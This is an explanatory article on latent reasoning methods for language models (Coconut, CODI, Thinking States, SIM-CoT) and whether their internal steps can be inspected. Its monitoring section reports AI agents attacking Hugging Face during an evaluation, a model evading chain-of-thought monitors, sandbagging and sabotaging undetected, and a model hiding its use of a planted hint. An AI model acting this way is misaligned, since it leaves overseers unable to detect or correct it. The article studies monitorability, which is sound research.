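# Language-supervised latent states and sparse feature bottlenecks: can latent reasoning be made inspectable?

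## Latent reasoning and what it means to inspect it

In latent reasoning, a language model works through the intermediate steps of a problem as vectors (lists of numbers) instead of text. In the more familiar technique, chain of thought (CoT), the model writes out its steps in words or equations before it answers. Latent reasoning uses fewer tokens, and its proponents hope it will solve some problems that written reasoning handles badly, but people can't read the steps directly. Several research groups have tried to make the steps inspectable. Most tie the vectors to written reasoning during training, while a design called LSTR forces each internal step through a few features that a person might be able to name.

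### From tokens to latent states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers that mix in information from earlier tokens. The vector that leaves the top layer at position $t$ is the last hidden state, $h_t$. In GPT-2 Small, the 124-million-parameter model behind many of the experiments on latent reasoning, this vector has 768 entries. To get from there to a word, the model multiplies $h_t$ by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each of about 50,000 tokens. Every token receives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

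$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. That token carries at most about 16 bits of information, however much the hidden state held.

A word problem might ask how long Carmen spent solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus if each crossword takes her 10 minutes and each sudoku takes 5. Without CoT, a model has to produce "70" straight after the question. With CoT, it first writes 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70, and each written result becomes an input to the next step. This makes a large difference for small models. In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 Small on grade-school problems of this kind. The model got 19.1% of the test answers right when the training data gave only the answers and 44.1% when it also gave the steps.

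Writing out those steps takes extra tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, counted 31 tokens per problem for a GPT-2 that writes its steps and about 3 for one that answers directly. A latent reasoning model takes extra steps without writing them out. Instead of choosing a token, it uses $h_t$ itself as the next input, usually six times in a row, before it returns to text for the answer. In the same count, the two best-known methods, Coconut and CODI, needed about 9 and 12 tokens.

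### Coconut and CODI

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". One marker token opens the latent mode and another closes it. Between the markers, the inputs are hidden states where embeddings would normally stand:

$$E_t = [e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}]$$

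Here $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$, and $x_i$ is the opening marker. The architecture barely changes, but training is difficult because no dataset contains the correct hidden states.

Hao and colleagues address this with a curriculum. Training begins with a model that writes all its steps. At stage $k$, $k \times c$ latent steps replace the first $k$ written steps in each training example, where $c$ is a number fixed in advance. With $c = 1$, Carmen's problem at stage one consists of the question, one latent step, and then the text "5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70" with the answer. By stage three, only the answer follows the latent steps. The loss, the error that training reduces, covers only the remaining text. Since the latent steps are ordinary vectors, training can pass the correction back through them and adjust how the model computes them.

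At stage one the model has to predict "30 + 40" without having written 30, so a latent step that makes 30 available in any encoding, readable or not, will lower the loss. At the last stage the model only has to predict 70, so even that indirect pressure to encode 30 disappears. Hao and colleagues say that their objective does not push a latent step to compress the text it replaced, only to help predict what comes later. They consider this an advantage, since the model may find better representations than language offers.

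CODI does without the stages. Shen and colleagues train one model on two tasks at once. In the teacher task the model learns to write the correct steps and the answer. In the student task it runs through six latent steps (each hidden state passes through a small extra network before it goes back in) and then produces the answer. A third term in the loss links the two tasks at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer itself:

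$$L = \alpha L_{\text{teacher}} + \beta L_{\text{student}} + \gamma L_{\text{KD}}, \qquad L_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \left| \mathrm{sg}[h^{l}_{\text{teacher}}] - h^{l}_{\text{student}} \right|$$

$L_{\text{KD}}$ measures how far the student's hidden states at the colon are from the teacher's, averaged over the model's $M$ layers. The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that this term updates only the student's side. The reasoning is that when the written steps precede the colon, its hidden states already hold what the model needs from those steps, so a student that reaches similar states in another way has done similar work. Shen and colleagues also delete the last written step from the training traces, which for Carmen would be 30 + 40 = 70. If that step stayed in, the teacher could copy 70 from it, and the hidden states at the colon would hold a copied number instead of the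 results of the reasoning.

With GPT-2 Small, CODI reached 43.7%, nearly matching written steps and well above the 34.1% that Hao and colleagues had reported for Coconut. The gap was wider with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, where CODI reached 55.6% and written steps reached 61.6%. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies CODI and Coconut to models as large as a four-billion-parameter Qwen3, which is still very small compared with a commercial system.

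Both methods, then, learn from written reasoning, and neither has a term in its loss that makes a latent state readable. CODI's latent steps have no targets of their own at all; the written trace reaches them only by way of the colon and the answer. Shen and colleagues think this is why their model overfits less. If readable states turn up anyway, they are a by-product. (Thinking States, a later method, starts from the other end and makes its latent states out of written thoughts.)

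Most of the written traces come from GSM8K-Aug, a set of about 385,000 training problems that GPT-4 produced by extending GSM8K, an older collection of grade-school word problems. Its makers stripped the explanatory prose from the solutions, so each trace is a string of equations like the three for Carmen. Models do worse on the version that keeps the prose, where CODI on GPT-2 drops from 43.7% to 35.3%. The equations make inspection easier to study because they give researchers a short list of numbers to look for. But they are also about the easiest kind of reasoning to recognise inside a vector, and finding "30" where it should be doesn't show that a method can recognise a plan, a doubt or a motive.

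### Why anyone wants to read the steps

Much of the interest comes from chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring, in which a person or a second model reads the written steps for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described it as a promising but fragile safety method and asked developers of frontier models to consider how their design decisions affect it. Their call carried weight because they came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), among others. They acknowledged that the method would miss some misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports experiments in which monitors that read the CoT did better than monitors that saw only a model's actions, and longer chains were typically easier to monitor. Latent reasoning is designed to shorten or remove those chains.

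An incident in July 2026 illustrated the practical value of being able to inspect a model's reasoning. OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

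The written chain has since become less useful for inspecting a model's reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their CoT, and took this as good news. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the new model controls its CoT better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI added that these findings come largely from tests in which someone instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. Still, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing a "substantial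 decrease".

The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which evades CoT monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looked for causes. It used two proxies for monitorability, which were how well a model reasons without CoT and how well it can control the CoT it writes. Better base models and some architecture changes improved reasoning without CoT, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the CoT. The researchers admit that both proxies are imperfect, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models scale.

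Commercial practice comes closest to latent reasoning in model architecture. In September 2026 Kahn reported, following The Information, that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which a block of layers runs several times on its own output before the model writes anything. *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, a Quanta Magazine article reposted by TRAILS, the University of Maryland's AI institute, describes an earlier research model with eight layers. Four of them form the repeating block, so 25 passes make the model 104 layers deep, with no text in between. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep reasoning legible and that monitoring would get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki is a co-author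 of the 2025 call. OpenAI later fired Korbak and Balesni, who had joined the company, along with a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the three say they had raised concerns about opaque architectures, while OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information.

A readable chain of thought may still mislead. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a planted hint to answer a question but mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. It also describes a UK AISI simulation in which one OpenAI model checked the records of another. The checker missed 19% of violations when given only the actions and 51% when also given the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card does not give the number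 of records or explain the drop in detection, so the size of the effect should not carry much weight. The direction is still a concern, because a plausible explanation seems to have led the checker to dismiss a correct suspicion.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) tries to repair monitorability by rewarding a model for chains that are informative about its own output, with no monitor in the training loop. It reports improvement in all three of the deliberately degraded models it tested. OpenAI no longer relies on text alone. The first layer of its monitoring system consists of activation probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. At least one large laboratory therefore already reads internal vectors, at least to flag trouble,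 though recovering a line of reasoning from them requires much more.

### Tools for reading a vector

The cheapest tool is vocabulary projection. It takes a latent state, multiplies it by the same matrix $W$ that the model uses to choose words, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. A toy model with two-number states and three tokens is enough to show it:

```
state (2, 1);  token rows: "30" = (1, 0.5), "40" = (0.5, 1), "plus" = (-1, 0)
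scores 2.5, 2.0, -2.0;  probabilities 62%, 37%, 1%;  the state reads as "30"
```

For Carmen's problem, from the GSM8K-Aug test set, Dilgren and Wiegreffe projected the latent states of a Coconut model onto its vocabulary. The top-ranked tokens were 30, 40 and 70 at successive points, and separators and end-of-text marks elsewhere. The method needs no training, but it yields only single tokens, and a latent state that the model never turns into a word may not line up with the directions for words.

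A sparse autoencoder drops the vocabulary and learns its own dictionary. It is a small network that takes in a vector, describes it as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, and rebuilds the vector from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active directions. Each direction is a sparse feature. One common way to enforce sparsity is a Top-k bottleneck, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1 and four features:

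```
state (3, 4);  features (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8), (-0.8, 0.6);  activations 3, 4, 5, 0
keep the largest: 0, 0, 5, 0;  rebuilt state 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)
```

One active feature now represents two numbers that both mattered. The features have no names, so someone has to look at the inputs that activate the third feature and guess what they have in common. That guess can be wrong even when the features reproduce the original numbers perfectly.

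A transcoder has the same form but a different target. Where a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the vector it received, a transcoder takes the input of some component of the model and predicts that component's *output*. Each feature has one direction that it detects in the input and another that it adds to the output. Suppose the third feature above detects (0.6, 0.8) and adds (2, 0):

```
input (3, 4);  feature activation 5;  the component's true output is (10, 1)
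predicted output 5 × (2, 0) = (10, 0);  left unexplained: (0, 1)
```

A sparse autoencoder describes what a vector contains, and a transcoder describes what a component does with it. The unexplained (0, 1) could be noise, but it could equally be the part that determines the answer.

### Readability, causal relevance and completeness

None of these tools alone can show whether a latent state has been understood. Three properties matter, and a method can have one without the others.

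A latent state is *readable* if a person can put its content into words. Suppose a model answers Carmen's problem correctly, and vocabulary projection gives "30" for its first latent state and "40" for its second. Both states are readable, and the numbers match the correct written steps.

*Causal relevance* means that changing the state changes the answer. We can test this by replacing the first latent state with one that reads "50", taken from a run in which Carmen solved five crosswords. The reading predicts that the answer will change from 70 to 90, which is 50 + 40. If the model still answers 70, the original "30" was readable but did not affect the answer, and the model got its total some other way, perhaps directly from the numbers in the question. If the answer changes to 12, the state matters, but the reading doesn't explain how. An answer of 90 is much stronger evidence for the reading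 than an answer of 12 is for any particular meaning, because almost any large enough disturbance will break a neural network. A state can also be causally relevant but unreadable, at least with this tool. For example, it might project to nothing better than "whereas" and still change the answer to 90 when swapped.

*Completeness* means that nothing important for the answer travels outside the part under inspection. Suppose the first state reads as "30" and passes the swap test, while the second reads as punctuation and can be replaced with no effect. The model still answers 70, so it must have obtained the 40 somewhere else. Someone who inspected only the latent states would have a correct and causally confirmed account of the crosswords but no account of the sudokus.

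This is possible in Coconut and CODI because the vector that returns as the next input is only one of the channels that carry information forward. Through attention, every later position also has access to the question and to intermediate results stored at each layer for each earlier position. The same is true of a model that writes its steps, so written CoT is not complete either. But anyone can edit written CoT. For example, a reader can replace "30" with "50", let the model continue, and see whether it writes 90.

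## Thinking States: latent states made from written thoughts

Thinking States restores some of the ability to edit a model's reasoning that Coconut and CODI give up. The model writes short thoughts in ordinary tokens while it is still reading the question, and it computes each latent state from the thought it has just written. Amos, Caciularu and colleagues at Google Research developed the method mainly for speed (*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, 2026). The thoughts never join the text that the model attends to, so its context doesn't grow as it reasons. Amos and colleagues also claim that the method makes reasoning more interpretable, since anyone can read the thoughts. It is harder to establish whether the thoughts account for the answer, because the model can also draw on other information.

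### How a thought becomes a state

The model reads a question in chunks of $c$ tokens each. Every chunk goes through the same cycle:

$$\tilde{X}_i = X_i + S_i$$

$$H_i = M(\tilde{X}_i \mid \tilde{X}_{<i})$$

$$Z_{i+1} = T(H_i)$$

$$S_{i+1} = C(Z_{i+1})$$

$X_i$ holds the vectors for the tokens of chunk $i$ after the model's first layer, one row per token. The state $S_i$ has the same shape, so the model can add it to $X_i$ row by row. The first chunk's state is all zeros because no thought comes before it. $M$ stands for the layers above the first, which process the chunk while attending to all the earlier chunks, and $H_i$ is the output of the second-to-last layer.

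A small add-on called the Thinking Block, $T$, starts from $H_i$ and writes the thought $Z_{i+1}$ one token at a time until it produces an end marker. If there is nothing to work out yet, it produces only the end marker. The Compression Block, $C$, then turns the thought into the state for the next chunk. It runs the thought through one layer and keeps the last $c$ vectors, padding any thought that is too short, so every state is the same size. The Thinking Block also has one layer, initialized from the model's last layer, which already turns vectors into words. The Compression Block is initialized from the model's first layer.

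The loop runs from a deep layer back to a shallow one, so the model can use almost all of its layers to form each thought and build on the previous one. Amos and colleagues tested how much this depth matters by varying the layer from which the Thinking Block takes its input in a 28-layer Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on maths problems rose steadily with depth and was nearly 20 percentage points higher at the deepest setting than at the shallowest. The shallow loops ran faster because the layers above them had to process the question only once.

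One of their examples is a question about a coin: "A coin's state is heads. Alice flips, then Bob flips. What's the state?" If each clause happened to fill one chunk, the model would work through it like this:

| Chunk | Text | State added | Thought written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A coin's state is heads. | zeros | heads |
| 2 | Alice flips, | C(heads) | tails |
| 3 | then Bob flips. | C(tails) | heads |
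| 4 | What's the state? | C(heads) | end marker only |

In chunk 2, the vectors for "Alice flips" also contain an encoding of "heads". The upper layers compute that a flip turns heads into tails, the Thinking Block writes "tails", and the Compression Block encodes that word for chunk 3. By chunk 4, the model has nothing left to work out, because it has just added an encoding of the answer, "heads", to the vectors it answers from.

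In practice, chunks have a fixed number of tokens, so they can split a clause or contain two steps. When a chunk contains two steps, the model writes both in a single thought, and the second doesn't get its own pass through the loop. Very small chunks each give the model fewer vectors to work with, and the question takes more rounds to read. In the maths experiments, medium-sized chunks worked best. Larger chunks were faster, but accuracy eventually fell as chunks grew beyond eight tokens.

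### Training on gold thoughts

Coconut and CODI have no correct hidden states to learn from. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that if only the final answer guides training, nothing directly guarantees that a latent state corresponds to a meaningful step. Thinking States avoids this problem because its states come from text, and gold traces supply the correct text.

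A gold trace lists the steps in order but doesn't show where in the question each step belongs. Amos and colleagues match every step to the earliest point at which a reader could infer it. A program can do this for coin flips, where each clause gives the coin a new state. For the maths problems, they gave the question and its steps to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it to insert a marker right after the phrase that completes the information needed for each step. In an example from their prompt, Hannah's first dog eats 1.5 cups of food a day and her second eats twice as much, so the marker for 1.5 × 2 = 3 goes right after "twice as much". The steps whose markers fall inside a chunk become that chunk's gold thought, and a chunk without step markers gets only the end marker. The model's input doesn't include the step markers.

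After this procedure, 375,101 of the 385,620 maths samples remained, or about 97%. A sample passed if removing the markers gave back exactly the original question and steps. This filtered out samples that Gemini had reworded, but not samples where it had put a marker in the wrong place, so the pass rate is only a partial measure of quality. A marker that comes too early would train the model to write a result before it has read the numbers.

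The model doesn't use its own thoughts during training. The Compression Block encodes the gold thought $Z_i^*$ instead, and the model adds the resulting state, $S_i^* = C(Z_i^*)$, to the chunk. This is called teacher forcing: at each step, the model continues from the correct previous output, whatever it would have produced itself. Since the training data contains all the gold thoughts in advance, the model can process every chunk in one parallel pass. The loss has two parts:

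$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{LM} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_{T}(Z_i, Z_i^*)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, and $\mathcal{L}_T$ penalises the Thinking Block when its output differs from the gold thought in any of the $K$ chunks.

Coconut can't train this way, because each of its latent steps needs the one before as input. Training therefore has to send the correction back through the whole chain, which is called backpropagation through time. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) reports that such recursive designs need one pass of the model per latent token and have to keep all the intermediate activations in memory. In Thinking States, the state that enters chunk 5 comes from fixed gold text in the training data, so no correction has to travel back through it to chunk 4. Amos and colleagues timed both kinds of training on 128-token inputs. With backpropagation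 through time, training time grew in proportion to the number of steps and had risen about tenfold at ten steps, while with Thinking States it stayed nearly flat.

The drawback is that the model is never trained on states made from wrong thoughts. When it answers a real question, its states come from its own thoughts, some of which are wrong.

### Reading a question in fewer rounds

Without gold thoughts, the chunks depend on one another again, and the model would have to read them one at a time. Amos and colleagues speed this up by relying on most chunks producing no thought. The model processes all the chunks in parallel as if every thought were empty, then looks for the first chunk that produced one. The results up to and including that chunk are correct, because there was no earlier thought to change them. The model stores them, adds the new state to the following chunk and reruns the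 rest.

Suppose that Carmen's puzzle problem fills 12 chunks and calls for thoughts after chunks 4, 7 and 10:

```
round 1: chunks 1-12;   chunk 4 writes "10 × 3 = 30";    keep chunks 1-4
round 2: chunks 5-12;   chunk 7 writes "5 × 8 = 40";     keep chunks 5-7
round 3: chunks 8-12;   chunk 10 writes "30 + 40 = 70";  keep chunks 8-10
round 4: chunks 11-12;  no new thought;                  finished
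```

If $|R|$ chunks write a thought, the procedure takes $|R|+1$ rounds. Here that means four rounds instead of twelve, with exactly the same result as reading chunk by chunk. The procedure saves no rounds on the coin question, because three of its four chunks write thoughts. Thoughts that later chunks write in an early round are provisional, so someone inspecting the model should read only the ones it keeps.

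### Accuracy and speed

Amos and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the same kind of grade-school maths data that Coconut and CODI use, and on two-hop questions, which require the model to combine two facts. In one version of the two-hop test, the training data supplied the facts, while the other version used only facts the base model already knew. The table shows accuracy, with speed relative to written CoT in brackets.

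| Method | Maths | Two-hop, facts in training data | Two-hop, facts already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written CoT | 60.50% (1×) | 54.79% (1×) | 43.07% (1×) |
| Thinking States | 42.22% (2.66×) | 54.91% (1.19×) | 43.05% (1.23×) |
| Coconut | 32.65% (3.14×) | 33.71% (1.14×) | 32.60% (1.21×) |
| iCoT | 34.00% (5.71×) | 28.84% (1.59×) | 36.31% (1.80×) |
| No CoT | 34.11% (5.59×) | 33.47% (1.89×) | 31.92% (2.03×) |

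(iCoT removes the written steps gradually during training until the model answers straight away.)

On two-hop questions, Thinking States matches written CoT and is somewhat faster. On maths problems, written CoT improves on direct answering by about 26 points and Thinking States by only 8. Part of this shortfall comes from problems where the question appears only in the last clause, after the model has already started to calculate.

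Amos and colleagues conclude that their method beats existing latent reasoning methods, but they ran only two of them. They left out CODI, which had come within half a point of written CoT on this kind of problem with GPT-2. They also left out SIM-CoT, which uses written steps to stabilise latent training and which Wei et al. (2026) report improves Coconut by 8.2% on GPT-2. Their Coconut score of 32.65% is also surprisingly low. It is below the same model's score when answering directly, and below the 34.1% that Hao and colleagues reported for a model with about a twelfth of the parameters. Amos and colleagues used the official Coconut code, mostly with its default settings, and also tried up to 21 latent steps. Accuracy stayed between 31% and 34%, while Coconut's speed advantage shrank from 3.14 to 1.38. They gave Coconut a fair chance, but beating it is weak evidence of how Thinking States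 would compare with CODI.

All of these numbers come from one February 2026 preprint, in which Amos and colleagues say they plan to release their code. No later version or independent replication seems to have appeared.

### Length generalization

The most striking results come from tasks that require the model to track something that changes. Parity is the coin question with more flips. In variable assignment, which is harder, the model might start with a = 1 and b = 2, read a = a + b, b = b + a and b = b + 3, and have to give the final values. The gold thoughts are "a=3", "b=5" and "b=8". Amos and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters, on sequences of up to 10, 20 or 40 operations until every method correctly answered all questions of the lengths used in training. They then tested it on sequences of up to 100 operations.

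| Task and method | Trained on up to 10 | Trained on up to 20 | Trained on up to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, no CoT | 54.67% | 57.50% | 59.60% |
| Parity, written CoT | 12.35% | 38.12% | 64.38% |
| Parity, Thinking States | 98.37% | 99.02% | 100.00% |
| Variables, no CoT | 2.15% | 2.17% | 2.19% |
| Variables, written CoT | 6.78% | 35.45% | 87.75% |
| Variables, Thinking States | 33.76% | 87.23% | 97.71% |

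On parity, Thinking States scores 98.37% and the CoT model scores 12.35%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the CoT model can't simply have miscounted. It must often have failed in a more basic way, perhaps by never reaching a valid answer. The model without CoT is a more informative comparison. It has the same base model as Thinking States and can attend to the whole question, yet it barely beats guessing on long sequences. The thoughts therefore very likely contribute to Thinking States' accuracy.

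The placement of the thoughts probably helps too. A model that writes its CoT after the question has to find the 57th flip in the text when it writes the 57th step. In Thinking States, the thought about a flip comes right where the flip is, so the model doesn't have to search for it. That would explain why training on ten flips is enough to handle a hundred. It would also fit the weaker score on variables, 33.76% after training on up to ten operations, since an operation such as b = b + a also needs a value that may have last appeared many chunks earlier.

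This is good indirect evidence that the model uses its states. A direct test would change one thought from "heads" to "tails" halfway through a sequence and check whether the final answer flips. It would be easy to run on this task, but Amos and colleagues don't report it.

### What can travel outside the thoughts

The equations support some further conclusions about inspection, though these come from analysing the architecture, not from experiments.

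Each state depends only on the text of one thought. If the model writes "tails" in two different problems, the Compression Block produces the same state both times. So a person who has read the thought has seen everything that went into the state. Vocabulary projection doesn't give the same assurance for Coconut, because the vector may contain much more than the top few tokens show. A researcher can also edit the thought and let the model continue from there, as with written CoT.

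The exact wording of a thought could still carry a hidden signal. A model might write 3 × 10 in some circumstances and 10 × 3 in others. Supervised training doesn't encourage this. The answer follows from gold thoughts during training, so the loss on the answer can change how the Compression Block encodes a thought and how the rest of the model uses it, but it can't train the Thinking Block to word its thoughts differently. This protection depends on the training method. Amos and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as a next step, so that the model can improve its thinking beyond human-written traces. A reward for correct answers would then affect the wording of the thoughts, as it already does in ordinary reasoning models.

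The larger gap is the cache, the stored vectors through which later tokens attend to earlier ones. Thinking States keeps it, which is why $\tilde{X}_{<i}$ appears in the second equation. Later chunks can use it, and so can the answer. The cached vectors are dense, and they may contain partial results that the model never wrote down. (LSTR's skip path, a dense map that runs beside its sparse features, raises a similar problem.)

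Carmen's problem shows that the model needs this route. A state encodes only the latest thought and enters only the next chunk, so the encoding of "10 × 3 = 30" enters chunk 5 and the encoding of "5 × 8 = 40" enters chunk 8. At chunk 10, the model has to write 30 + 40 = 70, but it receives an empty state because it wrote no thought at chunk 9. It must get both numbers through the cache or recompute them from the cached question. The model also needs the cache for the variable task, where the last thought in the example is "b=8" but the answer also has to include a = 3.

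The thoughts add readable information to the model at particular points, and dense vectors carry it from there. If a researcher changed the first thought to "10 × 3 = 50", the model could still attend to the 10 minutes and the 3 crosswords and answer 70. One of Amos and colleagues' examples suggests that the model does leave some work unwritten. It writes a single thought, that three quarters of the 8 units on each floor of a building is 6, and then correctly answers that 2 are unoccupied without writing the subtraction in any thought.

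*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) offers a way to bound how much reasoning could take place in the cache. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that a model can carry out without passing through something a person can interpret. In a standard transformer, information can move up through the layers or across to later tokens, but it can return to the first layer only through a written token. A chain that stays in the cache is therefore limited to the depth of a single forward pass. Thinking States has the same limit as long as its thoughts count as interpretable, because information can return to earlier layers only through those thoughts while the model reads the question. A calculation with more dependent steps than fit in one forward pass therefore has to go through them.

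One pass can still include many sequential operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 4,490 elementary operations in sequence for the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Grade-school arithmetic requires far fewer. So does the coin task, since a network can combine flips in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so handle 100 flips in seven rounds. The model's limited depth therefore doesn't force it to write down the state of the coin. The evidence that it relies on its thoughts is that the model without CoT failed, evidently because it hadn't learned any such shortcut.

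Whether the thoughts count as interpretable depends partly on the definition. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for deciding when text qualifies. The text should come from a model first trained to predict human-readable material, it should use only tokens whose meaning comes from that training, and no gradient should pass back through it. Thinking States does well on all three. But the paper also rules out designs that change how the model interprets its tokens, such as feeding back the sum of several token embeddings, because such inputs don't occur in pretraining. Thinking States does something similar when it adds an encoded thought to the vectors of the next question tokens. On a strict reading, the thoughts would fail the test and the opaque depth would grow with the number of chunks.

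Whether intermediate states are classified as opaque or interpretable can make a large difference. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the same kind of measure to a Google model that revises a block of text over many passes. The model is 28.6 times as deep as the corresponding ordinary model if its intermediate states are counted as opaque, and 1.1 times as deep if they are counted as interpretable. For Thinking States, "interpretable" seems the right classification as long as training remains supervised, because gold text determines what the thoughts should contain. Reinforcement learning would weaken the case for that classification.

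None of this settles how far the answers follow the thoughts in practice. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports that, in a test on pairs of twin problems, the answer followed the twin's reasoning in 97% of pairs with written CoT, 32% with CODI and 7% with Coconut. Amos and colleagues give no comparable figure for Thinking States. Independent causal studies don't provide one either, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe and *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) both examine Coconut and CODI.

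Another approach would be to block the route through the cache. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) does something like this with small latent models. It compares a version that can use the question and the cache while answering, as Coconut does, with one that can use only its latent states. This separates what those states contain from what the model could get by attending to the question again. An equivalent version of Thinking States would answer from its written thoughts alone. In the Carmen example, though, the last thought already contains 70, so a correct answer would not show how the model arrived at it. A stricter version would also stop the chunks from attending to one another. It would need a new kind of state that encoded all the previous thoughts instead of only the latest, because otherwise chunk 10 would have no access to the 30 and the 40.

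## Other methods that tie latent states to written reasoning steps

In Thinking States, text is part of the reasoning loop, so editing a thought also changes the next latent state. In SIM-CoT, LOTUS, CoLT and LSRL, the model computes its latent states first, much as Coconut does, and is trained so that another component can recover written steps from them. No later part of the model takes the recovered text as input, so changing "30" to "50" in that text does not affect the answer. A researcher would have to alter the latent vector instead.

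### SIM-CoT: a written step for every latent state

SIM-CoT was motivated by Coconut's instability when trained with more latent steps. Wei et al. found that accuracy generally improved with up to four steps, but training with five sometimes collapsed, and accuracy fell to 12.5%. The average distance between latent states was 4.2 in a failed model and 28.3 in a healthy one with the same number of states, so the failed model's states had become nearly identical. Projecting them onto the vocabulary gave mostly numbers and almost no operators such as + and −. Wei et al. attribute the collapse to the training objective, which doesn't specify which reasoning step each latent state should hold.

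SIM-CoT specifies this with a second language model, the decoder, which has the same architecture as the main one. The decoder receives a single latent state, $z_k$, and has to write the $k$-th gold step from it:

$$L_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k} \log P_{\text{dec}}(s_k \mid z_k)$$

Here $s_k$ is the text of step $k$, and $P_{\text{dec}}$ is the probability that the decoder gives it, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. As in Thinking States, training uses teacher forcing, so the decoder also sees the gold tokens that come earlier in the same step. The full loss adds this term to the ordinary loss on the answer, with weights $a$ and $b$:

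$$L = a\,L_{\text{step}} + b\,L_{\text{answer}}$$

The correction from the first term passes through the decoder and $z_k$ into the main model, which learns to produce states that the decoder can turn into the right steps. The decoder never sees the question. If it did, it could work out the step itself, and the latent state might contribute nothing.

The main model produces its answer from the question and the latent states, without using the decoder's output. Developers can therefore drop the decoder after training, and the model runs as fast as it would have without SIM-CoT. Someone who wants to inspect the reasoning can keep the decoder and run it separately. In one example from Wei et al., about a watermelon harvest, four successive states decode to 0.3 × 120 = 36, 120 − 36 = 84, ¾ × 84 = 63 and 84 − 63 = 21. The model often keeps producing latent states after it has reached the answer.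 These decode to repeats of the final result, and Wei et al. omit them from their illustrations.

SIM-CoT is an addition to an existing method, so the useful comparison is between that method with and without SIM-CoT. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test problems.

| Model | Written CoT | Coconut | Coconut + SIM-CoT | CODI | CODI + SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7% | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.0% | 42.6% |
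| Llama, 1 billion | 58.4% | 33.2% | 42.2% | 52.7% | 56.1% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 71.5% | – | – | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 71.7% | – | – | 61.1% | 64.1% |

SIM-CoT improves Coconut a lot and CODI much less. On GPT-2 the gain over CODI is 0.6 points, although the paper's introduction gives it as 4.3. Shen et al. originally reported higher scores for CODI than Wei et al. did, and SIM-CoT has little or no advantage over those original scores. Shen et al.'s written-CoT scores were higher too, so the two groups' training setups probably differ. SIM-CoT still trails written CoT by 9.2 points at three billion parameters and 7.6 at eight billion, although Wei et al. describe it as closing the gap on larger models.

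The evidence for stability is stronger. SIM-CoT raised the average distance between five latent states to 32.8, and it continued to outperform Coconut with up to eight latent steps.

In a side experiment, Wei et al. gave the one-billion-parameter Llama a larger decoder, and accuracy dropped to 50.4% with three billion parameters and 50.0% with eight billion, below CODI without any decoder. They suspect that a decoder of the same size works better because it comes from the same model and represents things in a similar way. If so, the decoder and the latent states adapt to each other during training, and they may settle on an encoding that no other tool can read.

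A low step loss shows that the decoder can recover step $k$ from $z_k$, but not that the main model uses the step. A vector with 768 entries can hold a decodable copy of the step alongside whatever information the model relies on, and the model can still attend to the question.

### LOTUS: reading latent states through the model's own output head

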